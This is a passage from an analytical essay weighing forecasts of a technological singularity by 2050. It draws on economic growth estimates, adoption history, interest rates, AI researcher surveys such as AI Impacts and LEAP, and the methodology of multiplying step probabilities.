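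These tests are good for detecting a singularity that has already started but poor for predicting whether one will come by 2050. As Christiano pointed out, a fast-growing automated sector would hardly show in the figures until it was already large. The unemployment test is weaker still, because in the ten-task example everybody has a job even though output rises a hundredfold.

### How fast economists expect growth to be

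AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found that estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. The next table shows what some of the rates under discussion would mean if they lasted until 2050.

| Growth per year | Who has given a figure like this | Size of the economy in 2050 if it lasted from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
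| 2% | US official forecasters, for the next decade | 1.6 times |
| 4–5% | Ben Moll and Alex Imas, as a baseline for the next 10–15 years | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 10–15% | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–29 times |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | 540 times |

The official figures are slightly under 2%, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 1.5% to output over a decade, which is less than one ordinary year of growth.

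Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They advise people to imagine how rich the world will be before naming a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years, which sounds like a great change, takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

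They agree that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers. But it has to assume a good deal:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of on messy jobs, human services or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
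- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about 17%. But they aren't independent, because an AI good enough to automate research would also be unusually good at automating other work and stopping cyberattacks. The joint probability should therefore be higher than 17%.

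Moll has bet that US output per head will not jump by 15% in any year up to 2033. Arnold Kling, an economist who writes a newsletter, read the odds as four to one against such a jump, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). At those odds, someone betting on the jump breaks even if its chance is 20%. Neither the bet nor the essay extends to 2050. Moll and Imas say they aren't arguing about the distant future, and a reader could accept everything they say about the years to 2041 and still expect an explosion in the 2040s.

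Even AI companies don't usually treat explosive growth as their central case. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes three scenarios from Anthropic's economists. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but firms don't use it for everything it can do, and output is only 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI repeatedly improves itself and does nearly all knowledge work.

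Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) still make the most careful case that growth could explode, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define "explosive" as roughly ten times faster than today and give three reasons to expect it. If output can be used to expand the workforce, the old feedback loop between output and growth returns. AI workers can also multiply very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short time itself gives growth a large boost. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

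A survey from summer 2026 asked forecasters to suppose that AI progress would be rapid up to 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert then expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, and gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of at least 10%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists who doubted double-digit growth cited ageing populations, trade wars, the years it takes to build power plants, and the fact that no developed economy has ever sustained such a rate. That last reason is weaker than it sounds, because developed economies have also never had machines that could replace their workers.

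GDP growth may also be the wrong thing to forecast. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that GDP works well for comparing countries or decades but poorly for comparing possible futures. He thinks that, of two possible futures for 2046, people should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly. On this view, technology could transform everyday life by 2050 while measured growth stayed modest. A slow-growth forecast is therefore stronger evidence against an economic explosion than against a singularity in Vinge's sense.

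### How long adoption takes

Useful inventions have often taken decades to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Wolfers estimates that general gains took 20 years to appear for the personal computer and 60 for the industrial revolution, because firms first had to reorganise how people worked. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a delay as long as electricity's would end in 2060, the personal computer's in 2042 and the industrial revolution's in 2082.

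In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the same case, though they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example that AI could invent any number of compounds against cancer, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

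Scott Alexander agrees that adoption is hard but expects it to be faster this time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and actually doing half of them, and a 25% chance that less than three will. He argues that a firm adopting computers had to hire technicians and buy specialist software, whereas a capable AI could install itself and train the staff. He considers regulation the best argument for a longer delay, but notes that it has held up Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

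He also expects AI to pass the best human experts before ordinary firms have finished adopting the earlier, human-level systems. This is a strong reply to the claim that slow adoption rules out an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory can use its own AI without waiting for hospitals and insurers. It is a weaker reply to doubts that AI would transform the economy. Laboratories also need customers to pay for the next data centre, so very slow adoption could slow their research too.

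If AI can do most knowledge jobs by 2030, it could transform the economy by 2050 even if adoption took as long as it did for the personal computer. If AI can't do those jobs until 2040, adoption would have to be about twice as fast to meet the same date.

### Slowing down on purpose

Governments or firms could also choose to delay AI, which Chalmers would call a defeater. The economics writer Noah Smith reports in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that people in San Francisco constantly discuss whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow or pause AI progress so that self-improving AI doesn't get out of control. Some heads of AI companies have publicly asked for a more measured pace. According to ANI's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*, the brokerage Dolat Capital already treats a slowdown as a business risk because investors might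 have to wait longer for their returns.

An effective pause would need agreement between rivals. Alexander estimates that if the United States decided it wanted a pause and approached China, the talks would have a 15% chance of producing a well-designed one. He thinks even the first step would be out of character for the present US administration.

A pause would also have to be long to move an explosion from well before 2050 to after it. If the explosion would otherwise come in 2038, a five-year pause would move it to 2043 at the latest, and perhaps not that far, because chip factories might keep running during the pause and developers would then restart with far more computing power. For someone who expects the explosion in 2047, the same pause could move it past 2050. Governments can delay the economic effects more easily than the research, because they already license doctors, drugs and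 power stations and would not need a treaty.

### What interest rates suggest

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using interest rates to infer what investors, who have a great deal of money at stake, expect from AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill everyone, have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should therefore rise if investors expect either outcome. As *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains, this should raise rates even on US government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

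The standard formula is

r = ρ + θg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everybody were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Few investors are certain that AI will bring explosive growth or extinction, and their doubt makes a large difference to interest rates. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner if everyone is dead or hundreds of times richer by then, so investors would value it mainly for the chance that neither happens. If the probability of explosive growth or extinction is p, the bond's price is multiplied by 1 − p, and its yearly interest rate rises by −ln(1 − p)/30.

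| Chance of explosion or extinction within 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.7% |

On 23 November 2026 the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). Taken literally, the formula gives a chance of about 6% if the rate without AI would have been 3%. If it would have been 2%, the chance is 30%, and economists don't know that rate to within a percentage point. Long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't close to certain of an explosion by the 2050s, but we can't tell from them whether investors see a small chance or a substantial one.

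The ten-year real rate rose by about a percentage point in a year, and an auction on 19 November produced a rate of 2.9%, the highest at such an auction since 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year borrowing costs since February was in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't explain much of it. If AI expectations accounted for the whole percentage-point rise in the real rate, the formula would imply that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of an explosion within ten years by roughly 10 percentage points.

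The rise in interest rates has more ordinary explanations. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) points to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. Investors also expected the US central bank to raise rates in December to fight inflation. AI contributes to the rise, but companies that borrow to build data centres push up rates even if no lender expects a singularity. The ten-year real rate reached 4.41% in January 2000, well above its present level, and no explosive growth followed.

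When interest rates were lower, Chow and colleagues gave two possible explanations: either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating it. Such a mistake could last a long time because betting against it pays poorly. A trader who bets on higher rates may have to wait decades for a payoff, and the money would be worth little by then if AI had made everyone rich, or nothing if it had killed everyone. The trader profits earlier only if other investors change their minds.

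The theory may also be wrong about how people would react. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring goods that no money can buy today, as well as more of the same goods. Someone who expects a treatment in 2045 that adds thirty years of healthy life has a reason to save for it, and such saving would push interest rates down. Workers who expect to lose their wages to machines might also save more.

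Fear of owning too little when AI arrives could instead push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their share of the AI workforce to depend on their wealth when AI arrives. They compete to own capital, so bond sellers have to offer much higher interest to attract them. One-year rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, several times what lenders were getting in November 2026.

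## What experts forecast and how accurate they have been

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when they expect human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the latest survey, the median year was 2042. Other groups give dates from 2027 to the 2050s. How much weight these dates deserve depends on how the questions were worded and how earlier forecasts turned out.

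### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts sends its survey to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10%). After AI Impacts removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

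| Survey | Respondents | Median year for HLMI | Median year for full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 survey, which doesn't affect the argument.

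A 10% response rate would distort the dates only if the people who replied expected something different from those who didn't. Grace, in *FAQ*, explains that the invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, that AI Impacts pays respondents, and that surveys sent to this many people typically get about 10%. In 2023, she did find that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and expected HLMI sooner than others did. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. If they also expect HLMI sooner, as their employers' leaders do, a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

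AI Impacts asks each researcher for three pairs of years and probabilities, fits a smooth curve to them, and averages everyone's curves. The "median year" for HLMI is when the average probability reaches 50%, so most researchers may still think HLMI is unlikely by then. For example, if 40% of researchers were certain of HLMI by 2042 and the other 60% gave it a 17% chance, the average would be about 50%.

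HLMI is also not yet a singularity, and AI Impacts asked separately about what would follow it. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If HLMI arrives in 2042 and the chance rises steadily between those two points, it passes 50% in about 2066. But the median respondent also gave roughly even odds to the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. Researchers as a group therefore take an intelligence explosion seriously but don't expect one by 2050.

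### Fifty-six years between two questions

Researchers forecast full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI, and what they know about AI can't easily explain the gap. The HLMI question covers every task, while the automation question covers every occupation. Both include instructions to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

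Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the automation question, respondents also had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. With that occupation in mind, they may have given a date for it.

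Smaller changes of wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it arrives within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023 the respondents asked for a year put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI.

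Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind until they read the question. If so, neither 2042 nor 2098 is AI researchers' true forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a single estimate. It also finds that other writers have reported the HLMI dates far more widely than the automation dates. If they had favored the automation dates instead, the public would have heard that AI researchers expected machines to match people at the end of the century.

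Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts asks almost the same questions every time and the wording should distort the answers in roughly the same way. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 17 years earlier and the automation date 66 years earlier. Researchers clearly became more impressed with AI, even if the dates they gave were inconsistent.

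### The panel whose median is 2050

The forecast closest to "around 2050" comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters who answer new questions every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The institute counted an AI system as AGI if it met these conditions:

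- Customers can buy it.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median year of 2050 applies only if that happens. Including the other 20% lowers all the probabilities:

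| By the year | Chance if the panel agrees on AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it comes from multiplying medians from two separate questions, but quoting 2050 as the panel's unconditional median puts the forecast about seven years too early. The superforecasters' 2047 needs the same correction.

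The answer also depends on a future vote by panellists, who might take years to agree that an existing system meets the definition, or argue indefinitely over whether it covers "every" occupation. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 and a decade of argument could answer 2045.

Asking panellists to predict the panel's votes caused more trouble in an earlier wave. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panellists would choose each one as the closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the "rapid" scenario, and the institute first reported this as a probability. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will misjudge it as rapid. Another thinks there's a 23% chance that progress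 will be so rapid that the whole panel will choose that scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Both would answer 23%, although the first thinks rapid progress has no chance of happening. The institute reworded its report. This objection doesn't apply to the AGI question, which asks for the probability of a majority, but that question still has the problem of waiting for a vote.

The eighth wave also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. A singularity would presumably belong at level 10, or perhaps 9. The experts' answers had risen since the previous summer, and the superforecasters' had risen about twice as much.

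### Forecasts of 2027 and 2028

The most alarmed forecasters now give dates more than twenty years before the panel's. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, regularly forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. One is an "automated coder", AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

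The group's "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published on 10 November, made a much larger change. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

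These forecasts conflict with LEAP's, even allowing for differences in definition. The AI Futures Project gives AI at least a 35% chance of beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, yet the LEAP panel's overall chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the panel answered in spring, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic.

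According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), that report is the main new evidence behind the alarm. The article also describes the people who fear AI takeover as a small world, and according to it, most of them still expect extreme danger in a few years, not a few months. When several of them shorten their timelines in the same two weeks after reading the same report, they provide little more evidence than one of them would.

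A less closely connected group also gives early dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five, so about two-thirds put its arrival no later than 2031. But 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, which suggests that some of the others had a looser idea of AGI in mind. The sample is small, and an easier definition accounts for some of the difference from LEAP's forecasts.

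### Predictions that came too early

People who distrust all these dates can point to a long record of failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2001. Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves four years for his forecast to come true.

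One explanation for early dates is that people want to live to see the event. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected the technology to be ready when they were about seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau saw a similar hope among believers in the singularity. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the "Maes–Garreau law", the idea that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive at the last moment they could still benefit from it.

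In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before they die. They compared 95 dated predictions with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such clustering. A single person's predictions can seem to fit the pattern or not, depending on which date is used. Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029, his date for human-level AI, but 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. A prediction that falls within the predictor's lifetime also does little to prove bias, because a 45-year-old who honestly expects AI in 25 years will probably live to see it.

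The same study found a different pattern, in which more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. That is close enough to interest an audience but too far away to be checked soon. Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which people still cite as proof that expertise is worthless here. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and they agreed that the finding was wrong.

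The list of failures is also biased toward predictions that were too early, because it includes only those whose dates have passed. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive by 1990 was wrong, but someone who predicted 2050 can't be judged yet. The list therefore shows that enthusiasts have often been wrong, but not that forecasters in general expect AI too soon.

AI Impacts avoids this bias in its surveys by asking everybody, including people who would never volunteer a prediction. Here, too, researchers have sometimes revised their forecasts in the sceptics' direction. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey.

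### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too late

More recently, forecasters have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by several groups with what happened in the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd calculates that when they expected something within six months, adding up to a year to their estimate would have worked well.

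He includes his own forecasts as a member of LEAP. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

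Benchmarks are a narrow test because companies can train models directly for the skills being measured. But forecasters also underestimated AI revenue and the use of AI at work, which companies can't train a model for in the same way. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%. But they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

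The panel's newest short-term forecasts already seem to underestimate the pace of progress. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

Todd rates *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, as one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. At that pace, events that the scenario dates to the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the record so far covers the scenario's early stages, which mostly extended existing trends. It is much weaker evidence about the later stages, which depend on AI research speeding itself up.

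Eighteen months is a short period, and the misses aren't independent. AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd explains that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. If other forecasters hedged the same way, a single wrong assumption could account for most of the errors on his list. And if the fast trend ended, forecasters who had learned to rely on it would all predict advances too early.

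The HLMI median moved earlier in all three AI Impacts surveys after the first. This is weak evidence that researchers were adjusting too slowly, because nobody should be able to predict which way an unbiased forecast will be revised. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would move earlier one time in eight. The evidence is slightly stronger than that suggests, because a good forecaster's median year should tend to move later as time passes without the event.

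### A Millennium Prize problem by 2040

One LEAP question from 2025 now has an answer. The panel had to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and people had solved only one. The median estimate of 339 experts was 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave about 81% and another quarter only 30%.

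AI solved one about a year later. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. An earlier issue, *AI #189*, reports that in October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing on each.

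A forecaster who said 60% was not wrong, since events with a 60% chance usually happen. The surprise is that it took one year instead of fifteen. Suppose that each forecaster thought a solution equally likely in every year, as long as none had come yet. If the chance by 2040 is P, the chance in the first year is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/15)

| Chance given by 2040 | Implied chance in the first year | Squared error |
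|---|---|---|
| 81% (a quarter of experts) | 10.5% | 0.04 |
| 60% (median expert) | 5.9% | 0.16 |
| 30% (another quarter) | 2.3% | 0.49 |

The squared error, a standard score for forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 here because the event happened, and a lower score is better. Experts who expected AI to become more capable over time would have given the first year an even lower probability than the table does, so even the most optimistic quarter of experts must have been surprised.

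The result favours the optimistic quarter of forecasters over the pessimistic quarter by more than four to one. Someone who began with no preference between their views should think there is about an 80% chance that the optimists' view is the better guide to AI in mathematics. One question isn't enough to distinguish good judgement from luck, but this result fits the other misses on Todd's list. Todd had given a Millennium problem only a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027.

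The broader community was further off. Todd reports that the median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The same survey put HLMI in 2042. So researchers expected machines to do every task better than human workers twelve years before they expected a machine to solve a famous open problem. These answers are hard to reconcile, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because people might not have solved such a problem by 2042 either. They again suggest that researchers answer each question by how difficult it sounds, without making their answers consistent.

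It is less clear how much the results in mathematics should change a forecast for AGI. A computer can check a proof, so a machine can try a huge number of approaches and learn which ones work, but most jobs have no such check. A researcher's forecast could have been thirty years too late for mathematics and still be about right for nursing or running a company. But the proofs refute one common reason for late dates, the belief that AI systems can only recombine what people have already worked out.

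### Is mid-century a shared guess?

Agreement between forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached it separately. The surveys are large, but size removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of c, a survey of n people is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent opinions. With 1,580 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. Nobody has measured the correlation, but AI researchers read the same papers, use the same systems and were all surprised by ChatGPT in the same month.

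The experts may also have read one another's forecasts. Grace mentions that AI Impacts' invitations link to the results of its past surveys, so respondents could look up what colleagues had said. Half the respondents also see 10, 20 and 50 years mentioned in the question. Outside the surveys, anyone who follows the subject has heard Kurzweil's date of 2045, and since 2020 many have also heard Ajeya Cotra's estimate of about 2050, which she based on a comparison with the brain.

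The surveys' median forecast for HLMI, though, fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the predicted year moved earlier. It should have stayed about the same if researchers were simply repeating a customary year, and moved later if they were always placing HLMI at a comfortable distance. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus, who could revise at any time, had a median of 2062 for the first general AI system. It also reports that 63% of AI researchers in a smaller 2024 survey expected AGI within 20 years. People have evidently responded to what AI systems can do, though they all responded to the same systems.

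The forecasts also agree less about mid-century than their dates suggest. LEAP's AGI has to do only non-physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, while HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. HLMI is therefore much harder to reach, yet AI Impacts' respondents put it in 2042, while LEAP's experts gave the easier milestone even odds of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. If one group's forecast is right, the other's is probably wrong by a decade or more.

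## Whether it is overconfident to expect a singularity by 2050, or to dismiss one

Forecasters disagree about the date partly because they read the recent evidence differently. They also start with different estimates of how likely a singularity is, and any such estimate, high or low, needs reasons. Someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance before looking at any evidence will need far more persuading than someone who gave it a 50% chance.

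### Nielsen's three steps

Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, described meeting intelligent people who were certain that the idea was nonsense, and others who were just as certain that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. He didn't argue for a particular probability. Instead he asked which probabilities a reasonable person could hold, and split the event into three steps:

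- A: people build computers at least as intelligent as humans within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence.
- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

Each step requires the one before, so

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| B, if A happens | 10–90% | 20–80% |
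| C, if B happens | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

A sceptic multiplies the low ends of Nielsen's probability ranges, and an enthusiast multiplies the high ends. Nielsen ruled out more extreme numbers because nobody understood thought well enough to justify them. Giving step A a 1% chance would require a deep insight into why brains can do what computers can't. Giving it 99% would ignore unknown obstacles and the chance that civilisation suffers a serious setback within the century. He also cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely sure they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

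Nielsen was most struck by the low end of his estimates. Someone who doubts all three steps as strongly as he thought reasonable still gets a probability of one in 500, which is high for an event of this size.

This argument depends heavily on the 10% floor. If ignorance alone justified giving every step at least 10%, any three-step story about the future would get at least 0.1%. But it's easy to imagine more than a thousand such stories that exclude one another, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. So a step needs some evidence in its favour before it gets at least 10%. Step A has the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is physically possible, while step B has much less evidence behind it.

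Nielsen's estimate also covers the whole century to 2111. To estimate the chance of a singularity by 2050, we could replace his step A with the LEAP experts' overall chance of AGI by then, about 40%. With his moderate ranges for the other steps, the result is between 2% and 26%. That is slightly too high, because the self-improvement and the transformation would also have to happen before 2050.

### How multiplying can mislead

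Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't reason in this way at all. The encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his case, starting with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

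Three mistakes can produce a result like this. People avoid high probabilities, so they estimate each step's probability too low. They also forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have happened, since whatever got a candidate through four stages will probably help with the fifth. Finally, they leave out other routes to the same outcome.

Suppose someone splits the path to a singularity by 2050 into six steps and gives each a cautious 60% chance. The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect of correcting the three mistakes one at a time.

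| Correction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6⁶ | 5% |
| Raise each step to 70% | 0.7⁶ | 12% |
| Raise the last five to 85%, given that the earlier steps happened | 0.7 × 0.85⁵ | 31% |
| Add another route, with a 10% chance if this one fails | 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.1 | 38% |

None of the individual changes looks dramatic, but together they multiply the answer by eight.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that an enthusiast can use the same trick in the other direction, inflating a probability by listing many routes and slightly overrating each. Six independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 47% chance that at least one succeeds. If each route's chance is really 3%, that figure falls to 17%.

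Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is sound as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The blogger jefftk defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* as a useful habit that makes people think through the steps. He notes that Yudkowsky offers only two examples of failure, one of them a post by jefftk himself, and that businesses use the method all the time to estimate how many visitors will become customers, with fairly good results. Judging a chain of events as a single story can mislead as badly as listing many hurdles. According to the website Farnam Street, psychologists have found that people who judge the chain as a whole tend to rate it too likely, because they start from the chance of a single step and don't adjust far enough.

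Nielsen's version is fairly safe from these errors, because it has only three steps and uses conditional probabilities. But his caution about overconfidence limits the result, since anyone who won't go above 90% for any step can't get above 73% overall, however good their evidence. The formula also leaves out a singularity that starts from enhanced human brains.

### Seventy years without success

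Another approach is to ignore the steps and look at how long people have been trying. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 Open Philanthropy report, Davidson asks what someone should expect if they had been in isolation since 1956, the year of the conference that founded AI research. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about how the systems work.

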